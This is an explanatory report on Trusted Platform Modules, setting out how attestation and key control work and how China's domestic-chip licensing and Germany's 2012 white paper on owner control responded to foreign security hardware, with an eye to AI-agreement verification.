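# China's and Germany's Objections to Foreign Trusted Platform Modules, and What They Predict for AI Verification

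## What a Trusted Platform Module does and who holds its keys

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that keeps cryptographic keys inside a computer, records what software the computer has started, and can send outsiders a signed copy of that record. Most personal computers sold today contain one, as a separate chip or as a program running in a protected part of the processor. Companies use TPMs to tie disk-encryption keys to a particular machine and to check what a laptop is running before letting it onto their network.

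China and Germany have both objected to the chip on grounds of control. In the 2000s China kept foreign-made TPMs off its market and wrote a standard for a domestic counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module. In 2012 and 2013 the German government objected to terms under which the second version of the chip, TPM 2.0, together with Microsoft's Windows 8, would take control of a computer away from its owner. Neither government rejected the technology outright. China licensed domestic chips that followed the international standard and later voted for its second version, and a German policy paper supported TPMs on stated conditions. The disputes matter for AI because rival states that wanted to verify an AI agreement might have to share similar security hardware, located in one state and relied on by another.

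Five American companies, AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, founded the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the consortium that writes the TPM specification. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the TCG took over work an earlier alliance had begun in 1999. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) dated the announcement to 8 April 2003 and noted that the TCG had invited all 200 members of the earlier alliance to join. The five founders took the top tier of membership, which was also open to foreign firms. Fujitsu (2008) announced that it had joined at that level, with a right to a permanent seat on the board.

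Version 1.2 of the specification came out at a conference in Amsterdam later in 2003, according to eWeek (2003). TPM 2.0 followed in 2013, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *What is post quantum cryptography, and how is TCG implementing it?*. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it as a standard in 2015. The architecture volume of the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) gives the fullest account of how TPM 2.0 works. That edition appeared six years after the German dispute, so the texts German officials had may have differed in detail.

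### Roots of trust

A root of trust is a component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it can check it. In this literature, "trust" means only that behaviour is predictable. The Trusted Computing Group remarks that people also expect a thief to behave like a thief, so trust in this sense doesn't imply good behaviour.

A computer with a TPM has three such roots. The root of trust for storage is the TPM's shielded memory, and the root of trust for reporting is the TPM function that signs statements about that memory. The root of trust for measurement is the first set of instructions that the processor runs after power-on. It lies outside the TPM, in firmware (the built-in software that prepares the hardware for the operating system), which the computer's manufacturer normally supplies. If the firmware gives the TPM a false record, even a flawless TPM will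 put a valid signature on it.

Nobody can tell whether a root of trust is behaving properly by observing it. At best, a buyer can learn how it was built from a certificate that names the manufacturer and the level of security evaluation the product passed. This assurance depends on the reputations of the manufacturer and the evaluator, so a government that distrusts both gains little from the cryptography built on the root.

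### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed report from a security chip of what software a machine is running. It depends on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short number called a digest. Any change to the file produces an unrelated digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a digest chosen in advance.

The process begins at power-on. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe it as a chain in which each piece of code measures the next piece, meaning that it computes a digest of it, and records the result in the TPM before running it. The TPM keeps these records in special registers. Apart from a reset, software can change a register in only one way, which is to extend it:

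new value = hash(old value || measurement)

The sign || means the TPM joins the two numbers end to end before hashing them. Each value depends on the one before, so a single register can represent a whole sequence of measurements and their order.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hash is replaced with a simple rule that multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. Two machines start with their registers at 0 and boot in three stages. On the second machine, an intruder has altered the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.

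| Stage | Measurement, clean machine | Register | Measurement, altered machine | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 275 | 86 | 901 | 712 |
| Operating system kernel | 638 | 313 | 638 | 776 |

The kernel is the same on both machines, yet the registers end at 313 and 776. The altered boot loader cannot prevent this, because the firmware measured it before it ran. Once it is running, it can send the TPM any further measurements. Under the toy rule, it could hide the change by recording 175 instead of the kernel's true 638, which would bring the register back to 313. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

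Next the checker, perhaps a company's network server, sends the machine a fresh random number. The TPM combines the registers the checker asked about into one digest and signs it together with the random number, which stops a compromised machine from replaying a report it saved when its software was still clean. The TPM signs with an attestation key. It starts each of its own reports with a fixed header and will not use this key to sign outside data that starts with the same header, so software on the computer cannot write a false report and get it signed.

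The checker compares the result with the expected values. In practice, it also receives a log of the individual measurements. It recomputes the registers from the log and, if they match the signed digest, can check the log entry by entry. On the altered machine, it would find 901 instead of the expected 275, which would show that the boot loader had changed.

A checker also needs to know that the signature came from a TPM. Every TPM has an endorsement key, a key pair unique to that chip that lets others recognise it as genuine, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. Anyone who saw the same endorsement key in several places could link a machine's activities, so TCG encourages the use of separate attestation keys. Before certifying an attestation key, a certificate authority encrypts a challenge that only the chip with the right endorsement key can decrypt, and the chip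 releases the answer only if it also holds that attestation key. A checker can then follow the signatures from the report back to the authority, which relied on the chip maker's certificate. In a further certificate, the computer's manufacturer vouches that the chip is in that particular machine and has a sound connection to its processor.

All of this depends on the first instructions. If the intruder had replaced them, they could have sent the TPM 412, 275 and 638 and then started any software, and the checker would still have seen 313. A matching report also shows only that the software is the version the checker expected, and that version may still have flaws.

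### Reporting and refusing

In the example, the TPM recorded that the altered boot loader ran but did not stop it. This follows the Trusted Computing Group's design philosophy, under which a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

Secure Boot, a feature of the firmware, is the mechanism that blocks unapproved boot loaders. Before starting a boot loader, the firmware checks its digital signature against a list of keys, and it refuses to start one without an acceptable signature. Secure Boot and a TPM can each work without the other. Whoever chooses the keys on the list controls Secure Boot, and on most PCs that is the computer's manufacturer and Microsoft. Many Windows 8 machines introduced the two together, and the press often described them as a single chip that controls what a computer may run. Press descriptions of TPMs had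 been imprecise from the start. In 2003, eWeek wrote that they were on the hard drive, but they are on the mainboard.

The confusion is understandable, because a TPM can help stop an altered machine from working normally. Software can seal a key so that the TPM will use it only while the registers hold certain values. If that key unlocks the disk, an altered machine will start its boot loader but fail to read its files. Somebody has to set this up beforehand, so control depends on who did it.

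### Who can do what

The main keys in a TPM 2.0 derive from large random numbers, called seeds, which never leave the chip. The seed behind the endorsement key can come from the chip's own random number generator, or the chip maker can inject it from outside. TCG's rules allow nobody else to inject it. The stated reason for allowing injection is that generating one common type of key takes an unpredictable length of time, which is awkward on a production line, and a maker that injects the seed can compute the keys on faster equipment. But such a maker has, at least briefly, held everything it needs to impersonate the chip, and a buyer cannot confirm that it kept no copy of the seed. A copy would let the maker forge the chip's reports but would not by itself let it open the owner's files, because the keys for stored data come from a different seed, which the chip generates itself and replaces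 when an owner clears the TPM.

TCG also allows optional passwords that only the manufacturer "or some other privileged entity" knows. It suggests using them to recover from a firmware flaw, when the manufacturer needs to confirm that a repaired chip is running sound code before certifying it again. The passwords stop working when someone disables the part of the chip that handles endorsement keys.

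Whoever issues the certificates decides which chips are accepted as genuine. The Trusted Computing Group points out that an endorsement key without a certificate from a trusted party is no better than a key anyone could generate in ordinary software. A checker that accepts certificates from only three manufacturers therefore rejects a fourth manufacturer's chips, however good they are.

Whoever writes the firmware has more power than any other party once the machine is in use. They supply the root of trust for measurement. In TPM 2.0 they also have overall control of the chip, and can make the other parties' sections of the TPM unavailable, configure the registers, and replace the seeds. If an owner suspected that the chip maker had kept a copy of the endorsement seed, they could not replace it without the firmware's authorisation, and a new seed would make the maker's certificate useless.

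The operating system vendor's code is among the software that the chain measures, so its updates change the values that checkers must expect. TCG also expects the operating system to set the owner's passwords and manage them on the owner's behalf. On a Windows machine, Windows may therefore hold the owner's authority over the chip in practice, unless the owner steps in.

The owner keeps some limited control over the chip, and can reserve storage in it, decide how to use the keys for stored data, and clear it before selling the machine. The Trusted Computing Group stresses that control over a section of the TPM does not give any person or firmware access to a user's keys or data. This is a rule about how a compliant chip behaves, and the owner, like everyone else, has to trust that the chip complies.

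The party that checks a TPM's reports is easy to overlook because it owns nothing on the mainboard. If a bank or an employer admits only machines that report certain software, the owner can still run something else but will lose the connection. A TPM cannot impose such a policy, but it makes one far easier to enforce.

### From TPM 1.2 to TPM 2.0

The German complaint concerned the change from version 1.2 of the TPM to the next version. Under version 1.2, users had to opt in to using the TPM. The chip usually arrived switched off. Its owner enabled and activated it, typically through a firmware menu at the keyboard, and then took ownership by setting a password. Lecture slides by Norbert Pohlmann, of the University of Applied Sciences in Gelsenkirchen, show a component for this purpose, labeled "Opt-In", which stores whether the TPM is disabled. One owner password governed one hierarchy,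 the tree of keys in which each key protects those below it.

TPM 2.0 dropped this procedure. Its "simplified control model" needs no special provisioning, and all commands are available all the time, so that application developers can count on a working TPM wherever one is present. The single hierarchy became three lasting ones, each with its own seed, password and on-off switch:

- The platform hierarchy belongs to the firmware.
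- The storage hierarchy belongs to the owner.
- The endorsement hierarchy belongs to a "privacy administrator", often the same person as the owner, who controls the use of the endorsement key.

The holder of the proper password can turn off the storage hierarchy or the endorsement hierarchy. Only the firmware's authorisation can turn either back on during the same session, but both come back on automatically at the next full restart. The platform hierarchy comes on at every start. TCG's rules let the computer's manufacturer decide whether a user can stop the platform from using the TPM. Many manufacturers offer a switch in the firmware menu, so on those machines the practical difference from version 1.2 is smaller than the rules suggest, though an owner who wants a guarantee must still get it from the manufacturer.

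The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) had reasons for the redesign. Firmware has to check its own updates, and on some machines it also prevents overheating that could destroy the hardware or start a fire. Giving it a section of the TPM saves the cost of duplicate cryptographic circuits. Separating storage from endorsement also benefits the owner, because it keeps the chip's security uses apart from those that identify the machine. Version 2.0 also lets chip makers choose among cryptographic algorithms, including Chinese ones, while version 1.2 limited them to two. But *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)* lists "owner control" among the things the group set out to preserve, and it is hard to see the redesign as neutral between owner and firmware when the owner's powers in TPM 2.0 are a subset of the firmware's.

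### Separate chips and firmware TPMs

A discrete TPM is a chip with its own processor and memory, attached to the computer by a slow connection. In another set of slides, Pohlmann calls it a passive controller, physically separate from the main processor. It answers commands but does not issue them, and the computer can alter its memory only through those commands.

A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a special mode of the computer's main processor. The hardware reserves part of the memory for it and keeps ordinary software out. A firmware TPM accepts the same commands as a TPM on a separate chip, so the two look alike to the operating system, and the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) treats both as proper TPMs. Researchers have found flaws in both kinds.

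For a state worried about foreign control, discrete and firmware TPMs differ a good deal. A computer maker can buy a discrete chip from a domestic supplier and solder it onto an otherwise foreign machine, and a laboratory can take the chip apart separately from the rest of the machine. A firmware TPM has no separate part to replace. Its isolation depends on the processor, and TCG leaves the security of its updates to the computer manufacturer, so a state that distrusts the makers of the processor and the computer has to distrust the TPM as well.

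## China's case: security chips must be licensed and made at home

In the 2000s a TPM was usually a separate chip, and China regulated it separately from the rest of the computer. Foreign firms could still sell PCs in China, but any security chip on the mainboard had to come from a Chinese maker with a state licence. The fullest account of how this came about is a 2008 study by the German consultancy WIK for Germany's economics ministry. It relies on Chinese trade papers, company websites and expert opinions, and covers events in China up to August 2007.

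### The argument for a domestic chip

China's position is strongest as an argument about which firms a state can supervise. Put together from China's rules and from the views that WIK recorded, it runs as follows:

1. Ministries, banks and power companies will come to rely on security chips, both to keep keys and to report which machines are sound.
2. Nobody can tell from a chip's behaviour whether it is honest. A buyer has to go by what it knows about the firm that made the chip.
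3. The firms that make and certify TPMs are foreign, and a foreign government could put pressure on them in secret.
4. A government can supervise firms on its own territory. It can choose who designs the chips, restrict whom they employ and inspect their factories.
5. So the chips in important systems should come from domestic firms under state supervision.

The claim that no test can prove a chip trustworthy is sound. For example, no test of a finished chip would show whether its maker had kept a copy of the endorsement seed.

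The fear of foreign pressure had less direct evidence behind it, but Chinese officials had some reason to take it seriously. American firms still dominated the TCG. WIK traces the idea of hardware-secured computers to a 1997 design by researchers working for the US military, some of them formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. WIK also assumes that the NSA followed and supported the industry's work, but offers no evidence.

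The argument is most open to attack in its conclusion. A government that supervises a chip maker learns more about the firm, but the finished chip is as opaque as before. A Chinese bank that switches to a Chinese chip relies on a domestic maker and its regulator instead of a foreign maker. The switch is a clear gain for the Chinese state but a loss for anyone who has more to fear from that state than from an American firm. WIK notes that the authorities' work on information security included strong efforts to monitor opposition groups.

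The same reasoning applies to parts other than the TPM, since foreign firmware can feed a Chinese chip false measurements. Chinese planners saw this, and according to WIK, the government wanted Chinese firms to master every component of a PC, from the firmware and the mainboard to the operating system. It also wanted core technologies to come only from Chinese firms. It made an exception for processors and the chips that connect them to the rest of the machine, which it gave lower priority because China was so far behind in them.

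WIK traces the official concern to 1999, when Intel gave its Pentium III processor a serial number that others could check over the internet. WIK writes that China responded by physically disconnecting all government and military PCs from the internet, and that in the following years it shut Intel and especially Microsoft out of public contracts worth several billion dollars. WIK cites no source for either claim, and the first is sweeping enough to deserve some doubt. The same concern applies to TPMs, because an endorsement key is also a unique number in a foreign chip that outsiders can recognise.

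Chinese firms had commercial reasons to want the same policy. WIK found a widespread fear that trusted computing, the industry's name for TPMs and related technology, would be used to push Chinese companies out of world markets. Manufacturers with thin profit margins also hoped that secure PCs would set their products apart, and they kept asking for protection from foreign competitors.

Hardly anyone in China seems to have asked whether the chip took control away from the computer's owner. In a limited search of Chinese online media, forums and blogs, WIK found practically no discussion of users' rights or privacy. The one partial exception was copy protection for films and music, which Chinese commentators mostly saw as a way for Western companies to enforce their rights and extend their market power.

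### The 1999 regulation and the "core function" limit

The legal basis was older than the TPM. On 7 October 1999 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a regulation on commercial encryption. As Segal explains in *China, Encryption Policy, and International Influence*, it banned foreign encryption products and declared all commercial encryption standards a state secret. Only organisations the authorities had designated could make or sell encryption products, and the regulator limited how strong the encryption could be.

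The duties extended to users. Koops (2013), in *People's Republic of China*, part of a survey of encryption laws worldwide, notes that people could use only products the regulator had approved and needed its permission to use them. Users had until 31 January 2000 to register. Only foreign embassies and consulates were exempt.

Read literally, these rules covered almost every foreign computer, because web browsers and operating systems all contain some encryption. The regulator soon narrowed them, in a letter of clarification sent to American business groups in March 2000. Linux Today's *China eases crypto restrictions* relayed a press report that attributed the change to fears of losing foreign investment. According to DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, the letter was dated 13 March. It limited the rules to specialised hardware and software "for which encryption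 and decoding operations are core functions" and excluded mobile phones, Windows and browsers. Segal also lists laptops as exempt and says the regulator promised not to require key escrow, an arrangement in which firms deposit copies of their keys with the state.

It is less clear how long the exemption lasted. Koops thought that the letter seemed to cover only products from before 2000, and that newer ones seemed to need a licence. If so, a firm selling a new laptop in 2006 could not have relied on it. But DIGITALEUROPE writes that industry had relied on the exemption since 2000, and other accounts say that TPMs were later treated differently because of a decision that they were "core" encryption products. That decision would have been pointless if the exemption had already lapsed. Foreign companies evidently still valued the exemption many years later, since Carnegie Endowment (2021) reports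 that the first draft of China's Encryption Law caused concern by leaving it out.

The rules became stricter for products inside the limit. The Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA), which licenses cryptographic products, issued provisions in 2005 on research, manufacture and sales. According to WIK, only organisations selected by OSCCA could develop encryption products, and they could not employ foreign nationals. Shops needed a state concession, and nobody could sell encryption products developed and made by foreigners. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that keeps a database of trade restrictions, reports that in practice OSCCA certified only Chinese-owned firms, so foreign companies could not qualify by setting up a Chinese subsidiary.

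Foreign makers therefore had no lawful way to sell a TPM in China if it counted as an encryption product, but the rules did not apply if it counted as only a minor part of a laptop.

### HP and Dell in 2006

In April 2006, WIK writes, Chinese official bodies spread the news that Hewlett-Packard (HP) and Dell were selling PCs in China with foreign-made TPMs, probably in breach of OSCCA's rules. Further inquiries showed that both firms also supplied software with which users could activate the chip, so they could not say that it was lying dormant on the mainboard. They argued instead that the chip served only to identify users and could not encrypt. Together with the clarification of 2000, this gave them a simple defence:

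1. China's ban covers only products whose core function is encryption.
2. The TPM in these computers identifies users and does not encrypt.
3. So the ban does not cover it.

The claim that a TPM does not encrypt was weak. A TPM is far too slow to encrypt a whole disk by itself, but it encrypts and guards the keys that other software uses to do so. WIK's survey of the American market mentions software for encrypting files and securing e-mail on TPM-equipped machines from HP, IBM and Dell. HP and Dell might have meant that the machines they sold in China lacked such software, but that would describe only the machines as sold, and users could install other software later.

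OSCCA rejected the defence and found that TPMs were commercial encryption products. WIK reports the finding without the reasons, but the rules in force suggest an argument like this:

1. The clarification of 2000 exempts products in which encryption is a side function, such as laptops. It does not exempt specialised encryption hardware.
2. A TPM is specialised hardware for making, storing and using cryptographic keys.
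3. Putting a TPM inside a laptop does not change what the TPM is.
4. Nobody may sell foreign-made encryption products in China.
5. So nobody may sell a laptop in China with a foreign-made TPM inside it.

The disputed step concerns putting the chip inside a laptop. HP and Dell would have done better to argue that a regulator should judge the product a customer buys, and that this product, a laptop, was exempt. The wording of the clarification allows this reading. But OSCCA's reading has a practical advantage. If the exemption covered everything inside a laptop, a foreign firm could bring any encryption device into China by first soldering it to a mainboard.

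*商用密码管理条例* (2023), the Chinese State Council's revision of the 1999 regulation, defines commercial cryptography to include both encryption and security authentication. Under that definition, even a chip that only identified users would be a cryptographic product.

WIK reports that some of the firms' Chinese critics, including academics and market research institutes, argued instead that PCs with foreign TPMs threatened domestic industry, and demanded stricter rules. This objection hardly depends on whether the chip encrypts, since a foreign chip that only identified users would take just as much business from a Chinese maker.

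HP and Dell stopped selling their TPM-equipped computers in China. Foreign brands could still sell PCs with Chinese TPMs, and Asus, a Taiwanese company, and Sony began to offer PCs there with chips from the Chinese maker Sinosun. Intel and Microsoft helped Sinosun and Lenovo test whether their chips worked with other firms' products. WIK says Intel and Microsoft hoped to secure or enlarge their place in the Chinese market.

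### 2006 or 2007?

Sources disagree about when OSCCA began to treat TPMs as encryption products. WIK dates the change to spring 2006, citing a market researcher's report from May of that year. ECIPE dates it to 2007 and says it also covered smart cards.

The two dates probably refer to separate acts. In 2006 OSCCA ruled on the computers that HP and Dell were selling. In 2007 it issued provisions that allowed Chinese organisations and citizens to use only encryption products it had licensed. WIK cites the same provisions as the source of a ban on local firms building foreign TPMs into Chinese hardware. A database of trade restrictions would naturally record the year of the general rule. A leaked cable from the US Embassy Beijing (2008) also describes rules that tightened in stages, with new requirements in 2006 and 2007 that foreign companies register the encryption-enabled products they used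 in China.

WIK says that an order against using foreign encryption products followed soon after OSCCA's finding, but the newspaper article it cites for the order appeared on 15 March 2006, before the news about HP and Dell. The article may have been about the 2005 sales provisions, which already banned the sale of foreign-made encryption products. This casts doubt on WIK's date for the order, but not on the May 2006 report. The best reading is that OSCCA classed TPMs as encryption products in 2006 and that the general ban on using foreign encryption products came in 2007.

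### Lenovo, Sinosun and Jetway

By the time WIK wrote, OSCCA had issued companies about 300 licences to distribute encryption products, three of them for TPMs. WIK thought OSCCA kept the number low mainly because it wanted close control, but also quoted the view that three licences were enough for competition among chip makers.

| | Lenovo | Sinosun | Jetway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Eleven scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 1984 | A security specialist dating from 1995 | A joint venture of Wuhan University and Academy institutes from the late 1990s |
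| First TPM | 2005, under the name Hengzhi | 2005 | Mid-2004 |
| TCG version 1.2 | Reported as fully compatible | Reported as compatible | Deliberately incompatible |
| Position by 2007 | Other PC makers held back from using its chip | On most mainboards made for the Chinese market | No known customer for its chip |

Lenovo was by then the world's third-largest computer maker and had bought IBM's PC business. WIK says Lenovo planned to expand worldwide. Lenovo also wanted Chinese security hardware to work with foreign products as far as possible. Other Chinese manufacturers had reservations about the Hengzhi, according to WIK, and Lenovo's size may have been one reason. WIK doesn't give that reason, but it says they saw Sinosun as a niche supplier rather than a competitor. A few months after the Hengzhi came out, the PC maker Tongfang presented a computer with a Sinosun TPM, and the other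 manufacturers followed.

Jetway took the argument for domestic control furthest. It set out to redevelop everything, including the hardware, firmware, operating system and application software, to make the result "truly trustable". In its design, only hardware built around a Chinese core would have the right to access the operating system and the programs running on it. The company worked in consultation with the government and expected military orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It conceded that its approach caused large technical problems and that Chinese partners were hard to win over.

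All three firms met the demand for a licensed domestic maker, so PC manufacturers chose the chip that worked with Intel's and Microsoft's products. An incompatible chip had an advantage only for buyers who distrusted the international design itself, and in 2007 the only apparent buyer of that kind was the army.

OSCCA did not distrust the design in that way. WIK reports that it checked domestically made TPMs against version 1.2 of the specification from the TCG, a consortium led by American firms. Passing this check cannot have been a condition of every licence, because OSCCA had also licensed Jetway. Version 1.2 prescribes RSA, an encryption and signing method devised by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and SHA-1, a hash function designed by the NSA. If the reports of full compatibility are right, OSCCA had approved chips that ran American algorithms. Up to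 2007, then, OSCCA used licences to control who could make the chips, but largely left open whose algorithms they used.

Some popular accounts contradict those reports about the Hengzhi, saying that it did the work of a TPM but did not follow the TCG's specification. Most of the evidence favours WIK's statement that it followed the specification. Lenovo had a seat on the TCG's board and was arguing in China for compatibility with foreign products, and Intel and Microsoft were helping it with compatibility tests. WIK also singles out Jetway as the licensed maker whose chips did not conform, which would be odd if the Hengzhi had not conformed either.

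The Hengzhi chip of 2005 was most likely compatible with version 1.2. This evidence is indirect, because Lenovo kept the details of its research private and no published test settles the matter. The contrary claim may come partly from that secrecy, or from confusion with the security chips that Chinese firms made after December 2007 to a different, national specification. The Hengzhi may also have both followed version 1.2 and contained Chinese algorithms, which would make both descriptions partly right.

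### Government and military buyers

The Chinese state created much of the demand for security chips, which gave its ban on foreign TPMs more effect. In 2006 according to WIK, or 2007 according to Segal, the Ministry of Public Security sorted the country's information systems into five levels by how much damage a failure would do. At level 3 and above, where a failure could harm national security, operators had to use trusted systems and undergo official inspections, once a year at level 3 and twice a year at level 4. The sectors affected included government, banking, telecommunications, energy, transport, hospitals, education and defence. Segal adds that systems at level 3 or above had to rely mainly on technology with Chinese intellectual property.

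WIK estimated that the Chinese market for secure PCs would reach about five million machines in 2008, worth around 800 million euros. Government offices would account for 60 per cent of demand and the military for another 10 per cent. Several public programmes also offered universities and companies research grants worth millions of dollars.

The largest trial involved Great Wall, a state-owned company that was among the biggest suppliers of computers to the government and the army. It began work on trusted PCs in 2002 and presented its first models in 2005. Government and army offices then tested more than 50,000 of these PCs, according to WIK, which cites a Chinese industry news report. The size of the trial shows that the state was willing to buy trusted PCs in large numbers, but it is little evidence of how secure they were.

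Great Wall presented a second generation on 8 August 2007 and claimed it was the most secure PC on the Chinese market. The TPM came from Sinosun, the operating system was an adapted version of Linux, and Great Wall built the hard disk itself, with physically separate areas for different users. Every component except the processor was Chinese.

The government planned to go much further and have all administrative offices and the military use only computers with trusted computing technology by 2010. WIK recorded this as a target, intended to improve national security and make Chinese suppliers more competitive abroad. The requirements for such a computer were not well defined. All the large Chinese makers sold a "Safe PC" with a TPM, but the products' other features varied widely, and some added only a fingerprint reader. Inspur, a competitor of Great Wall, complained that much of the market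 was selling a concept rather than a product with fixed properties.

### The Trusted Cryptography Module

The lack of a common definition was one reason to write a national standard. The first attempt came from the China Trusted Computing Group, which started in January 2005 and had about 120 members from ministries, universities and industry. It was supposed to set the aims of a national policy and coordinate the companies, but it failed to produce a binding timetable.

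Its members disagreed about how independent China's technology should be. One camp thought a completely separate technology made little economic or political sense and wanted to work with the TCG. The other wanted China to make every key security technology itself and develop the root of trust entirely under national control. WIK expected a compromise in which China would incorporate most of the TCG's standards into its own and develop a small part itself.

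SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, writes that China set up a cryptography group for trusted computing in 2006, the year of the dispute with HP and Dell, to create a system with its own intellectual property. In December 2007 China issued the resulting specification, which defined the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

A TCM does the same kind of work as a TPM. *Trusted computing* (2012), a Chinese standard for testing TCMs, defines a TCM as the hardware module that provides cryptographic operations for a trusted computing platform. The main difference is the algorithms. The State Cryptography Administration's industry standard, *Trusted computing* (2012), lists SM2, SM3 and HMAC, and the text published by Code of China also refers to SM4. The SM algorithms are Chinese, while HMAC is an international method that can use any hash function to check whether a message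 is genuine.

| Task | TPM 1.2 | TCM, as of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing reports and other public-key operations | RSA | SM2, based on elliptic curves |
| Computing digests of software | SHA-1 | SM3 |
| Checking that a command is genuine | HMAC with SHA-1 | HMAC with SM3 |
| Encrypting with a single shared key | Optional | SM4 |

The steps of an attestation stay the same, but almost every value changes. The registers are larger, because an SM3 digest is 256 bits long and a SHA-1 digest is 160. In TPM 1.2, the endorsement key, the attestation keys and the key at the top of the storage hierarchy are all RSA keys. Neither these keys nor their certificates can carry over to a chip that signs with SM2. A bank or an employer whose software supports only RSA can't verify a report from a TCM, even if the report is true.

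The new algorithms protected China against one danger, that a foreign agency knew of a weakness in RSA or SHA-1 and kept it secret. This is a weaker case than the one for domestic chips, because chips are hard to inspect, while RSA and SHA-1 are public and mathematicians anywhere, including in China, can look for flaws in them. Foreigners had less opportunity to examine Chinese cryptography while China treated it as a state secret.

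China allowed foreign algorithms in some security products. The US Embassy's cable records that in May 2008 Qiang Zhijun, the director of the encryption regulator, told an American trade official that secure databases, operating systems, routers and smart-card operating systems could use public foreign algorithms if they passed tests in the regulator's laboratories and their makers handed over the source code. For the PC's security chip, however, the state replaced foreign cryptography with its own. Security may explain the difference, since reading source code would not show whether a chip maker had kept copies of the keys. The embassy saw the TCM as part of a wider effort to promote Chinese standards, control sensitive technology and rely less on foreign suppliers.

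Together with the licensing rules, the TCM gave China control over who designed and made the security chip, which algorithms it used and who certified it as genuine. An American firm could no longer use a stored copy of the chip's keys to forge its reports, but a Chinese maker still could. The computer's owner could check the Chinese maker no better than HP's customers had been able to check a foreign one.

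The TCM also did not secure the parts of the computer outside the chip. Like a TPM, it will sign false measurements if the firmware supplies them. Chinese firms such as Great Wall and Nanjing Bysoft were developing their own firmware, which would have reduced this risk on machines that used it. But even Great Wall's most Chinese PC had a foreign processor, and everything a computer does passes through its processor. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, now groups the TPM and the TCM together as early "passive" modules. It promotes a newer design in which the security module intervenes while the machine is starting and running, without waiting for a request from the processor.

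## Germany's case: the owner must have sole control

The German government objected to the control that the suppliers of a computer's security chip, firmware and operating system might keep after the sale. It set no condition about the chip maker's nationality, whereas China's rules depended on who had made the chip.

Germany's *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012) sets out this position most fully, in four pages of numbered points. It is dated August 2012, but the interior ministry did not publish it until 19 November, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2012), which campaigns for software that anyone may use, study and change.

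By then the German government had been following the technology for almost ten years. On 3 April 2003, five days before the TCG announced its founding, it answered parliamentary questions about the module and Palladium, a security system that Microsoft was planning for Windows, in *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003). The opposition members who asked the questions had already noticed that the industry might later build the module into processors.

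### What the white paper demanded

Germany's central demand was that device owners have complete control of all the trusted computing security systems in their devices, meaning they can manage and monitor them. The German Federal Government defined trusted computing broadly enough to include Secure Boot where it builds on the TCG's standards or on closely related technology. Owners would therefore need control over which boot loaders the firmware accepts, as well as over the TPM. Some products of the time clearly did not meet this demand. Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* reported, from an interview with an industry executive, that nobody could turn Secure Boot off on Windows RT, an edition of Windows for tablets, though owners of ordinary Windows 8 PCs could.

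The complete control called for in the white paper did not include the ability to forge the chip's reports. An owner who chose to use attestation could therefore still send a bank a report that the bank had reason to believe.

Owners could pass some of their control to users or administrators. They could also pass it to an outsider such as the manufacturer, but only by conscious and informed consent. They had to know, among other things, that the outsider's measures might later make the device unavailable. A paragraph in a licence agreement seems unlikely to meet this standard.

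The government also wanted makers to deliver devices with these systems switched off, and owners to be able to switch them off again later. Switching them off must not affect hardware or software that does not use them. For example, if an agency turns off a laptop's TPM, it may lose access to a disk whose key it had sealed in the chip, but its browser and word processor must work as before.

The rule was stricter for public administration and national security, where the owner needed sole control. The owner could "under no circumstances" be forced to give up even part of that control to third parties outside the administration's sphere of influence. A state-owned data centre is inside that sphere, so it could presumably manage a ministry's chips, but a foreign software company could not insist on managing them as a condition of sale. Because the rule refers to force, there is some doubt about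 whether a ministry could share control voluntarily, but the demand for sole control suggests that it could not.

The government called on manufacturers to offer private buyers devices that leave their owners in complete control. This is a weaker request, because a single such product on the market would partly satisfy it. It is slightly inconsistent with the general rule that every device should arrive with these systems turned off.

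The German government also wanted owners to know what they were controlling. Only fully documented functions could run, with no hidden processes, and makers had to explain the technology in language that owners could understand. The standards had to be open to everyone, including non-members of the TCG, without licence fees. The government also did not want the technology to change the general legal and social conditions for using digital content. This was the only concern that overlapped with those of the Chinese commentators who saw trusted computing as copy protection for Western firms.

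The white paper stated policy and included no penalties. Matthias Kirschner, the FSFE's coordinator for Germany, welcomed it and said the government now had to apply it when buying hardware.

### Certified chips, separate from the processor

Documentation can't prove that a chip has no undocumented functions. The government therefore also required every TPM to hold a certificate of at least EAL4+ under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. To obtain one, a maker writes down what its product protects and against which threats. An independent laboratory then checks the product against those claims, and a public authority issues the certificate. In Germany that authority is the BSI, the Federal Office for Information Security, which belongs to the interior ministry.

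The evaluation levels run from 1 to 7, and a higher level means the laboratory has examined more evidence. At level 4, the laboratory studies the design and at least part of the source code or circuit plans, repeats some of the maker's tests, and looks for ways to break the product. The plus sign in EAL4+ means the product also met at least one requirement beyond level 4. The German Federal Government described EAL4+ as "resistant against moderate attack potential".

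An intelligence agency with years to work and expensive equipment has more than moderate means, so EAL4+ was a weak standard for anyone worried mainly about a foreign state. The laboratory also checks only the claims submitted to it, so the certificate shows how well a chip resists attack but not necessarily who controls it. A chip could earn the certificate and still arrive switched on, with the firmware in overall control.

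In security-critical networks, such as those of public authorities, the government would accept only certified TPMs. It insisted that other hardware components must not be able to influence a TPM. A firmware TPM can hardly meet that condition because it runs as a program inside the main processor, though the government did not argue against firmware TPMs by name. According to the white paper, only discrete TPMs "currently" qualified, so a firmware TPM with the right certificate might have qualified later.

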